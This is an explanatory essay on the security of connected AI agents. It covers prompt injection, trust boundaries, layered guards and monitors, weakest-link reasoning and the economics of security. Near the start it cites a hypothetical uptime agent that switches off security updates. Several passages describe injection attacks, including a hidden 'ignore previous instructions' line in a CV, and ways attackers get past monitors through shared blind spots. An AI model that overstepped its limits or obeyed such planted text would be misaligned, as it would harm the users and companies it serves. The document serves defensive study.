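# Limits of cybersecurity for interconnected AI systems: the weakest-link problem and what defenders can achieve

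## What is being protected when AI systems are connected to each other?

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computer systems, and the information and services they hold, from people who would misuse them. Its methods developed around programs that carry out fixed instructions. A large language model is instead trained on a great deal of text, and it responds to text by producing a likely continuation. On its own, it can only produce text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, reading and writing files, buying things, or running code. Agents now read messages from strangers, use services run by other firms, and pass work to other agents.

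AI agents are in wide use. Millions of people and thousands of enterprises use those of the AI search company Perplexity, according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written for the company in reply to a US government inquiry. A common saying in security is that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. If that is right, agents are hard to secure, because they consist of many components from many suppliers.

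### A company assistant

A mid-sized company might give its accounts department an AI assistant that reads the department's email, searches the shared files, sends messages and pays invoices. A clerk asks it to deal with the supplier mail. The main agent, called the orchestrator because it hands out parts of the task, opens the inbox and finds forty messages. Long attachments would be expensive to process with its own model, so it passes them to a sub-agent that runs on a cheaper model and only extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. When the sub-agent reports back, the orchestrator finds the matching purchase order in the shared files, calls the payment tool and tells the supplier that the money is on its way, all without the clerk reading any of the messages or attachments.

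The company is invented, but the design is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, warns about a similar design, a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because every action runs under the agent's own trusted identity and the logs look normal. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out an assistant that pays invoices.

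### What there is to lose

Many of the definitions of *security* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary rest on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people who aren't authorised to see it, so the payroll spreadsheet stays inside the company. Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, so the account number on file for a supplier is correct. Availability means that authorised people can access and use a system when they need it, for instance at the end of the month. An attacker can target availability alone by feeding an agent material that makes it use up its computing capacity.

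Defenders of an agent must also protect the authority it has been given. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, describes how both information and authority pass between an agent and the people, tools and other agents around it, and how a tool call turns the model's output directly into a use of delegated authority. On that Monday, the clerk gave the assistant the right to spend the company's money and write in its name. A thief who gains use of that right can profit without ever seeing a confidential file.

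NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This includes more than software bugs. If nobody at the company double-checks payments under €5,000, that is a vulnerability even if all the code works.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers hostile inputs, poisoned training data and models with deliberate backdoors, but also models that nobody has tampered with and whose behaviour still threatens one of the three properties. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require a restart.

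No system can withstand every attack, so engineers begin with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends listing what is valuable, diagramming how data moves between the parts, and then questioning one's own assumptions, such as that open-source packages contain no malicious code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. An external attacker can only plant material that the agent may later fetch, a user-level attacker can write directly to the agent's input, and an internal attacker can alter the model or its memory. Kim and colleagues consider the external attacker the most constrained of the three, and highly realistic.

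A sensible starting threat model for the assistant is a stranger who knows the department's email address, can send any number of messages, cannot log in, and wants money. If the stranger turns out to be a supplier with write access to a shared folder, the threat model changes, and defences that were adequate before may no longer be enough.

### Inside an agent

NIST describes an agent system as, at a minimum, one generative model and scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools. The scaffolding assembles a long text, called the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request, notes from memory, any documents just fetched and the result of the last action. The model continues the text. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, the scaffolding carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the task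 is finished or something stops it.

Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which only fetch information (search, read a file), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (send an email, run a command, make a payment). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides memory into the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that persists between sessions, and learned habits of tool use. The persistent store matters most for the company because an email from March can influence a payment in June.

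Few of these parts belong to the company that relies on them. The division below is typical, though arrangements vary.

| Part | In the assistant | Who usually owns or runs it | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An expensive model for the orchestrator, a cheap one for the sub-agent | A model developer | Anyone whose text went into the training data |
| Instructions | Standing rules, e.g. "pay only against a purchase order" | The assistant's vendor and the company's own staff | Nobody, if all goes well |
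| Memory | Notes on suppliers and past payments | The company, often on a vendor's servers | Anyone whose message led to a note |
| Retrieved documents | Emails, attachments, shared files | The company stores them | Strangers, suppliers, every employee |
| Tools | Search, send, pay | The company, the vendor or a third party | The tool's maker, through its description and its results |
| Outside services | Bank, email host | Other firms | Those firms' staff, suppliers and attackers |
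| Sub-agent | Invoice reader | The company or another provider | Whoever wrote the invoice |

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may therefore call tools on servers whose security its operator cannot control. The paper cites a 2025 case in which a malicious update made one MCP server secretly copy every email it processed to an attacker, even though the server's customers had changed nothing.

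### Where the trust boundaries run

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data presumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation is meant to let data cross the line safely. Requests also cross these boundaries, and the receiving side often needs to check who is asking and whether they have permission.

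The assistant has at least six of these boundaries:

- Outside email enters the prompt. Anybody in the world can write it.
- Shared files enter the prompt. They feel internal, but some began as attachments from suppliers.
- The sub-agent's report goes to the orchestrator. It arrives from a colleague, so to speak, yet its content derives from strangers' invoices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, lists confusion over authority among the characteristic troubles of systems with an orchestrator.
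- Notes pass from today's session into memory, and from memory into later sessions.
- The model's output becomes a real message or a real payment. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) the name for this line is the action boundary, and it covers every interface through which an agent reaches or affects something worth protecting.
- Data and requests leave the company for the model developer, the bank and the tool providers. In a system that keeps its most sensitive processing inside protected hardware, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) still places document stores and tools outside the trust boundary, or only partly within it.

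The attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence a system. According to NIST's *attack surface* entry, an attacker might try to get in, cause an effect, or take data out at each point. The assistant's attack surface includes the inbox and less obvious points, such as a tool's description and the footnotes of a supplier's PDF.

### Prompt injection

MITRE's catalogue lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one message as a known mistake. Prompts routinely mix the two. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it and written to make the system act against its user's wishes.

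In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system uses a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and pastes the CV in below the model's instructions. A candidate has added hidden text to the CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that text, it has treated data as a command. The candidate needed no password or access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of what goes straight into the agent's input. NIST calls it agent hijacking when the planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions.

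The weakness is hard to remove because a language model processes instructions and data as a single run of text, with no built-in marker to separate them. How much damage it allows depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The CV reader has a source but a weak sink, because a successful attack only gets someone an interview. The company assistant has a source in its inbox and a more dangerous sink in its payment tool.

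### Three meanings of "open"

People who discuss the security of AI systems use the word "open" to mean different things, and their arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

A system can be open to input from strangers and to third-party tools, and Kim and colleagues grade agents on each. The input scale runs from agents that take in no external data, through those with a fixed set of sources, to those that accept anything. The tool scale runs from no tools, through known tools, to arbitrary tools. An agent that can use arbitrary tools may pick up one that nobody at the company has examined, and the six agencies warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones.

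A system can also have open code or open weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it, study it and alter their own copy. This kind of openness determines who can inspect and change the component, but not what the component reads. A company could run an open-weights model over its own ledgers on a machine with no network connection, and strangers would have no way to send it text. The assistant could run entirely on secret, proprietary models and still read whatever arrives by email.

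### Fewer successful attacks, or none

A defender can make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out, or can promise that no attack of a certain kind will succeed. Both are called "security", so a buyer can easily pay for one while believing it is the other.

A filter that catches 99 of every 100 malicious emails before they reach the assistant is a real improvement, but an attacker can send a hundred different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance, and a company that notices the first twenty emails may block the sender, which lowers it.

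Now suppose instead that the payment tool contains a few lines of ordinary code that refuse any bank account missing from an approved list. No number of emails, however they are worded, can then send money to an unlisted account, provided that the code is correct, no other route to the bank exists, and nothing in an email can change the list. This guarantee is narrow, because the assistant may still pay an approved supplier twice or email the payroll file to a stranger.

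The case for the filter is that partial protection is worth having. Microsoft advises that security is not "all or nothing", and that a measure that raises an attacker's costs, buys time for detection or limits the damage is much better than no measure. OpenAI takes the same view of its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections. One was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent against attacks of this sort. It aims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", and expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes rankings of common software risks, called it an "unresolved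 problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term, in nearly these words, as the risk that remains after all the chosen protections are in place. David C puts prompt injection in this category, tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The company with the assistant therefore has to decide how much money may leave the account before a person has to check, and that decision belongs to the finance director as much as to the engineers.

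## Is a system only as secure as its weakest link?

Some textbooks treat the weakest-link principle as a law. Diehl (2016), in *Law 6*, reasons that security results from many elements working together, so it cannot be stronger than the weakest of them, and quotes Sun Tzu's advice to avoid what is strong and strike at what is weak. Others have doubted the principle for decades. Network World's *Stronger than the weakest link* (1999) reported that a committee of the US National Research Council had challenged it in the study *Trust in Cyberspace*.

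Many practitioners seem to believe both that a system is only as secure as its weakest link and that adding layers of protection helps. *The Security Processes* lists principles from the security writer Bruce Schneier that include "Secure the Weakest Link" and "Provide Defense in Depth". Defence in depth means placing several protections in an attacker's way, so that the failure of one is not enough to let the attacker in. If a system were always only as secure as its weakest part, the extra protections would waste money, because they would leave that part as weak as before.

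The principle is easier to test as a formula, in which a system's probability of holding under attack equals the lowest such probability among its parts.

### Minimum, product and maximum

Suppose a thief can reach the company's money through either of two parts of the assistant. The email host's login page stops the thief with probability 0.95, and the sub-agent that reads invoices does so with probability 0.80. By the minimum rule, the system stops the thief with probability 0.80.

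If the two parts fail independently, that figure is too high. The company keeps its money only when both parts hold, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The thief wins in the 20% of cases where the invoice reader fails, and in another 4% where the reader holds but the login page fails. A series system, which works only if every part works, can therefore be weaker than its weakest part. When the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, a rule engineers call Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser.

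The maximum rule applies when a thief has to defeat both parts, perhaps by logging in and then fooling the invoice reader. The system is then at least as strong as its strongest part, which holds with probability 0.95. If the parts fail independently, both fail together only 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time, so the system holds with probability 0.99.

| Rule | When it is exact | Parts of 0.95 and 0.80 | Fifty parts of 0.99 |
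|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | One breach is enough, and failures overlap as much as they can | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Product | One breach is enough, and failures are independent | 0.76 | about 0.605 |
| Maximum | The attacker must breach every part, and failures overlap as much as they can | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With two parts, the minimum and the product are close. With fifty, the minimum gives a failure rate of 1%, while the product gives one of about 40%. Fifty is a realistic number for an AI agent, counting its tools, its outside services and the software libraries they rely on.

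The minimum is really an upper limit. However the failures are related, a system in which any one breach is enough cannot do better than its weakest part, and it does that well only if the other parts never fail except when the weakest one does. So "only as secure as" should be "at most as secure as". For systems in which the attacker must breach everything, the maximum is a lower limit in the same way. (The economist Hal Varian applied similar rules to the effort people put into protecting a shared system, which is a question about incentives more than probability.)

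### An attacker picks the target

Lusser's law comes from the study of machines that break by chance. A bolt doesn't rust faster because a bridge depends on it, but attackers look for the part whose failure would benefit them.

If one of a building's fifty doors has a broken lock, someone who tries a single door at random has a 2% chance of getting in, but a burglar who knows about the lock gets in every time. An inspector could truthfully report that 98% of the doors are locked, but the owner couldn't use that figure to judge the risk from this burglar.

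Software makes the difference larger. Suppose the invoice reader returns the wrong account number whenever a footnote contains a particular forty-character string. That string may never appear in an honest invoice, so the reader would seem perfectly reliable through years of normal use, but a thief who discovers the string will type it into every invoice.

It therefore matters what a figure like 0.99 measures. If it is the company's confidence that a part has no usable flaw, a thief who can examine all fifty parts needs only one flaw to get in, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 0.605, or about 39.5%. The figure could instead be the share of attacks that a part repels, in which case the number of attacks matters as much as the number of parts.

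In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) model how a rational attacker chooses targets. The attacker and the defender each decide how much costly force to put on each target, without seeing the other's decision, and the larger force wins the target. A network is "weakest-link" if the defender must hold every target, and "best-shot" if holding one is enough. In every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own, an attack on a weakest-link network puts force on just one target, picked at random, so the defender doesn't know which target will be attacked. An attack on a best-shot network has to put force on every target.

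The result changes when chance helps decide who wins at each target. Kovenock and Roberson contrast their model with an earlier one by Clark and Konrad, in which the larger force at a target is more likely to win but not certain to. In that model, the attacker strikes every target. Prompt injection is probably closer to the earlier model. An email costs almost nothing to send, and whether it works depends partly on chance, so a thief has little reason to try only one way in.

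### Hoepman's objection

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that the principle is wrong because nobody competent builds a secure system as a chain. Engineers overbuild secure systems, as they do planes and bridges. A plane can land after losing an engine, and a suspension bridge doesn't fall when one screw breaks.

In Hoepman's security examples, an attacker who breaks one protection still faces others. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock on a house still has to get past the alarm, so the house is as secure as that lock and the alarm combined. A company may have a firewall, monitoring software behind it and antivirus programs on each computer. A payment-card system may record every transaction, so that when a criminal breaks a card and raises its balance, the operator notices spending that doesn't match and blacklists the card. The criminal gains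 only a few days' use of it. Hoepman proposes replacing the chain metaphor with a wall that people shoot at, where each broken protection is a hole and most holes are too small to crawl through.

The chain and the layers fit together if one counts routes instead of parts. The protections along any route from the outside to the target are layers, because an attacker has to beat all of them. The routes themselves form a chain, because the attacker needs only one. Kovenock and Roberson's full model has this structure, with an attacker who wins by taking any one of several networks. Hoepman's burglar chooses the back door because its lock is worse, but the alarm covers that door too. A cellar window that the alarm doesn't cover would be the weakest route even if it had the best lock in the house.

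I would put less weight on the bridge and the plane, since screws and engines mostly fail by chance.

An article in *The Economist* made a similar comparison in September 2025, recommending that AI engineers build in redundancy as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust their iron. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) agrees that software built on language models generally needs tolerances and redundancy, but disagrees that this works for security, where "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the one attack in a hundred that gets through. He would rather remove a capability that data theft depends on, such as the agent's means of sending data out.

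### How quickly repeated attempts add up

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the email filter that misses 1% of attacks, this chance rises from 0.634 after 100 tries to 0.951 after 300. An attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt becomes ten times less likely to work, the attacker therefore needs to send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success, which may or may not be a burden.

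In practice, attackers' success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

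A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a given kind of attack never works against the set-up at half of all companies and works 2% of the time at the other half. The average success rate is 1% per try. After 300 tries at each company, the attacker has beaten nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so the overall success rate is about 50%. If every company had the same 1% risk per try, it would be about 95%. A company that doesn't know which half it is in can take little reassurance from the lower figure.

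Newer models do much better on such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen on a more recent Gray Swan benchmark. Those attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas an adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method until something works. Anthropic also reports a test closer to an adaptive attack, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on forty coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each.

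Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then switched on a guard, a program that inspects a model's input or output and blocks what a policy forbids. This one looked for planted instructions in the results of tool calls. The success rate per attempt fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The guard's value therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the test scenarios, and because real attackers who keep trying are more likely to get caught. In a separate test of browser agents with stronger safeguards, no attack succeeded in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, though those attacks had originally been developed against an older model.

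### What a second layer buys

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It sets out the standard calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates. If a filter on incoming email misses 10% of attacks, and a check on outgoing payments independently misses 10%, then 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. A third independent layer of the same quality would reduce this to 0.1%.

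Suppose that 5% of all attacks get past both layers for a shared reason, perhaps because neither can read text inside an image. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. If these other misses are independent, both layers miss about 0.3% of all attacks this way. In total, about 5.3% of attacks get through, five times the 1% expected if all misses were independent. A third layer with the same blind spot would only bring the figure down to about 5.0%.

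Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several protections fail at once because they share a flaw. They often measure it with the beta factor, the probability that when one protection fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. Here it is 0.5, since half of each layer's misses come from the shared flaw. But the 5.3% figure is an average over a fixed mix of attacks. A thief who discovers that neither layer reads images will put every message in an image and get through every time.

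Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the layers' failures are uncorrelated, the chance that an attack gets past both is the product of its chances of getting past each. In the example, the correlation ρ is about 0.47. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without removing it, and here the second layer still cuts successful attacks by nearly half, from 10% to 5.3%. They also cite earlier work on combined classifiers showing that an attacker who targets a property they share can defeat them all with the effort needed to defeat one.

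The made-up figure of 5.3% is close to a measured one. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested monitors, which are programs that check each of an agent's actions just before it happens and can stop it. The test used 560 written examples of actions that the monitors should block. Two language-model judges from the same developer each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A list of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly what independence predicts.

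A buyer comparing monitors one at a time would have chosen the two judges. In the same experiment, an extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule list's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Pairing judges from different developers helped little.

Yang's results come from a fixed set of examples with no adaptive attacker, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish that they are independent. The rules were not written for cloud and infrastructure work, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from that area.

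Language models may share flaws for reasons that a buyer can't easily see. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Both studied ordinary wrong answers, so they don't show how often one attack fools two models, but they are a reason not to assume that models fail independently. A company can't find shared errors by watching for disagreement because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, two models that agree may both be right or may share an error.

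Putting layers of defence in different places should help. Anthropic combines a guard on what its agents read with a monitor on what they do, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both. That is true, but it doesn't show how often an attack that defeats one also defeats the other. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether an agent's protections fail independently enough for defence in depth to provide real assurance.

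### The principle applied to the company assistant

The weakest-link principle works well when compromising any one of several parts is enough for the attacker and the attacker can find the weakest. Suppose the thief wants the payroll file, and nothing checks the assistant's outgoing mail. Planted text can reach the assistant's prompt through the inbox or the shared folder. If the company buys an excellent filter for the inbox and leaves the folder alone, a dishonest supplier with write access to the folder can still plant text there just as easily, so the company should spend its next euro on the folder.

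Claude Fable 5.1 provides a real example. When a safeguard detects cybersecurity or biology content that it would block, it can pass the request to an older model. In the test with the trained attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had sent most of the traffic to the model that proved weaker in this test. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the safeguard determined which requests went where, and the two models did about equally well on Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks. The company's assistant is set up similarly, with a cheap model reading the documents that strangers send.

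For payments, the principle can be too pessimistic. A fraudulent invoice has to get past the email filter, then mislead the assistant, then get past the code that refuses any account missing from the approved list. The whole route is therefore much more secure than the filter, its weakest layer. The list is especially useful because it works differently from the filter. The code compares account numbers, so wording that fools a language model has no effect on it. But this independence is easy to lose. If a clerk adds new accounts to the list whenever the assistant's summary of an email says a supplier has changed banks, one well-written email can defeat both the assistant and the list.

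The principle understates the risk when a system has many parts or an attacker makes many attempts. If the assistant's weakest part stops 99% of malicious emails, the principle implies a 1% risk, but a thief who sends 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of success. The thief could also send one email to each of 300 companies with similar assistants. Each company's risk would be 1%, but the thief could expect about three victims. Connected agents may also pass an attack to each other. The product rule leaves out this spread, but experiments on groups of agents measure it.

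Limiting the number of tries helps against the first of these attacks. If the company blocks a sender after twenty suspicious emails, the chance that at least one works falls from 95% to about 18%, but the thief can get more tries by opening another email account.

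## Who decides how strong the weakest link is?

The company with the accounts assistant can buy a better email filter, but it can't make the model developer train a more careful model or make a stranger who published a free search tool go back and check the code. Each of these parties decides for itself how much to spend on security and pays for all of it, while everyone who relies on the assistant shares the benefit.

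Economists call something a public good if many people can benefit from it at once and nobody can easily shut others out. A city wall is one example, and the security of a shared system is often another. Economists usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest counts. Under the weakest-link rule, any one contributor can hold down the level for everyone.

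### Varian's model

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems. Two parties choose how much effort to make, x₁ and x₂. The system works with probability P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. More effort always raises P, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. A working system is worth vᵢ to party i, and each unit of effort costs that party cᵢ, so its expected payoff is

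P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

If the outcome depended only on one party's effort, that party would add effort until another unit cost more than it was worth. It would stop at vP′(x) = c, where P′(x) is the gain in probability from a little more effort. Since P′ falls as effort rises, a party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, would put in more effort.

Under the weakest-link rule, a party wastes any effort beyond the other's, because it doesn't raise the minimum. Each party will therefore match the other only up to its own stopping point. The best they can reach is the lower of the two stopping points, which belongs to the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio.

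Suppose the company and the toolmaker that makes its invoice reader each gain v = 10 if the system holds. A unit of effort costs the company c = 1 and the toolmaker c = 4, and a party that puts in x units makes its part reliable with probability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Each party stops adding effort when the marginal gain, v·e^(−x), equals c, so the reliability it would choose is 1 − c/v. That is 0.90 for the company and 0.60 for the toolmaker. Since the system is only as reliable as its weaker part, its reliability is 0.60, and the company can't raise it by working harder.

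A planner maximizing the combined benefit to both would have them make equal efforts. One more unit of effort from each costs 1 + 4 = 5, and a working system is worth 20 to the two together, so the planner would stop at e^(−x) = 5/20, for a reliability of 0.75. If reliability depended on the sum of their efforts instead, the company would do all the work and reach 0.90. The planner would also have the company do all the work, but would continue until e^(−x) = 1/20, for a reliability of 0.95.

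| How the efforts combine | Reliability if each party decides alone | Reliability under a planner |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest effort counts | 0.60 (at best) | 0.75 |
| Efforts add up | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The largest effort counts | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Moving from 0.60 to 0.75 raises the company's payoff from about 5.08 to 6.11 and lowers the toolmaker's from about 2.34 to 1.96. The company could therefore pay the toolmaker between roughly 0.4 and 1.0 to make the extra effort, and both would be better off. But this requires that the company can tell whether the toolmaker did the work.

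### When another party makes things worse

If every party had a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, reliability would be 0.60 whether there were two parties or two hundred, and a planner would also choose 0.60. An extra party lowers reliability only if its benefit-cost ratio is below everyone else's. Adding a party with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 7 would lower reliability to 0.30.

Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because in a varied population a larger group is more likely to include someone who gains little from security relative to the effort it takes. Where efforts add up, growth helps, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work easily. This result covers only how much effort each party makes. Even if all parties are equally careful, the product rule means that a system of fifty can be less reliable than a system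 of two.

A party with little at stake may not be careful, even if effort costs it little. Suppose a secure assistant is worth 100 to the company, 40 to the model developer and 2 to the author of the free search tool, and that a unit of effort costs them 5, 8 and 1. They would choose reliabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. The tool's author has the lowest costs but still determines how secure the assistant is, provided that a flaw in the tool is enough to let an attacker in. The company could pay the author, replace the tool, or restrict what the tool can reach so that its flaws matter less.

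The clerk may be in a similar position to the tool's author, because checking forty payments carefully takes most of a morning and the money belongs to somebody else.

### Protecting the system or only oneself

The toolmaker's 0.60 is the best case. Neither party has a reason to make more effort than the other, so the two can get stuck at any equal level from zero to 0.60. Varian treats the highest level as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it. It is also the only outcome if one party moves first and the other can see its choice.

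Laboratory results are consistent with this. In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), people who took turns behaved much as the theory predicts, while those who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg found that when each party's costs are secret, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient.

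Parties may also be able to insure themselves instead of contributing to the shared defence. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang let each party divide its budget between protection, which helps everyone, and self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces only its own losses. Suppose each party expects to lose 10 if it has neither, full protection costs 2, and full self-insurance costs 4. If every party protects fully, each pays 2 and loses nothing. But if the least careful party reaches less than 75% of full protection, the others do better to pay 4 for self-insurance and spend nothing on protection.

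In a large group, someone is very likely to lapse. If each of a hundred parties has a 2% chance of making no effort, the chance that at least one makes none is about 87%. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that even a rumour of one defector can make everyone switch to self-insurance.

They also consider an attacker who strikes only the least protected party, such as a spammer who needs some computers and doesn't care whose. Each party then tries to be slightly safer than the worst, and for almost all settings of the model the parties spend more in total than a planner would want. A thief looking for the company whose assistant is easiest to trick is one such attacker. Those companies compete to avoid being the weakest, whereas the suppliers of one assistant's parts all suffer when any of them fails.

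### Why strict liability fails and negligence works

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. If the toolmaker has to compensate the company in full after every failure, the company gets 10 whether or not the system fails, so it stops spending on security. Since the smallest effort sets the level of security, the toolmaker's effort is then useless too. Making the company liable to the toolmaker has the same effect with the roles reversed. If each had to compensate the other, the payments would cancel out, as if neither were liable.

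Strict liability can work where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, because the party with the lowest costs should do all the work anyway and the other can safely do nothing. Even then, Varian warns that generous compensation might lead people to seek injury, and that each failure of a large system could produce many plaintiffs.

Under a negligence rule, a party pays damages only if its care fell below a standard. In Varian's model, the court sets the standard at the planner's level, about 1.39 units of effort from each party in the example. If the company meets the standard and the toolmaker falls just short, the toolmaker must cover the company's expected loss of 2.5, and its own payoff drops from about 1.96 to −0.55. If the toolmaker exceeds the standard, it spends more without improving security, because the company's effort then sets the minimum. Each party therefore does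 best to meet the standard exactly, as long as the other does. Worse equilibria remain possible, but a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for.

The court has to know the right standard and be able to check who met it. It could easily find out whether the company kept a list of approved bank accounts. It would have a much harder time deciding how much effort a model developer owes its customers in defending against prompt injection, since more effort makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

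### Waiting to see what breaks

In Varian's model, parties underspend because others share the benefit. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that even a defender who bears every loss alone may spend little, because they may not know where the weakest link is.

In the "iterated weakest link" model, a defender can buy a defence against each possible attack but has only rough estimates of how much each attack would cost to carry out. The attacker knows the true costs and in every round uses the cheapest attack still open, provided it is profitable. If the defender then blocks that attack, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

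Böhme and Moore work through a case with 25 possible attacks, an asset worth $1 million, and a loss of $25,000 from each successful attack. A defender with perfect information buys 11 defences at the start and is never attacked. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once buys 12, while one who can add more later buys 9. The second defender is attacked in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the first, but its return on security spending is 53% rather than 31% because it spends less on defences it doesn't need. Under much greater uncertainty, the defender who can invest only once buys nothing and is attacked every round, while the one who can add more later buys 7 and is attacked in about 16% of rounds.

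Something similar happened when British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but criminals changed tactics faster than the banks had foreseen. They kept cloning British cards but used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud over the phone and internet rose far above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

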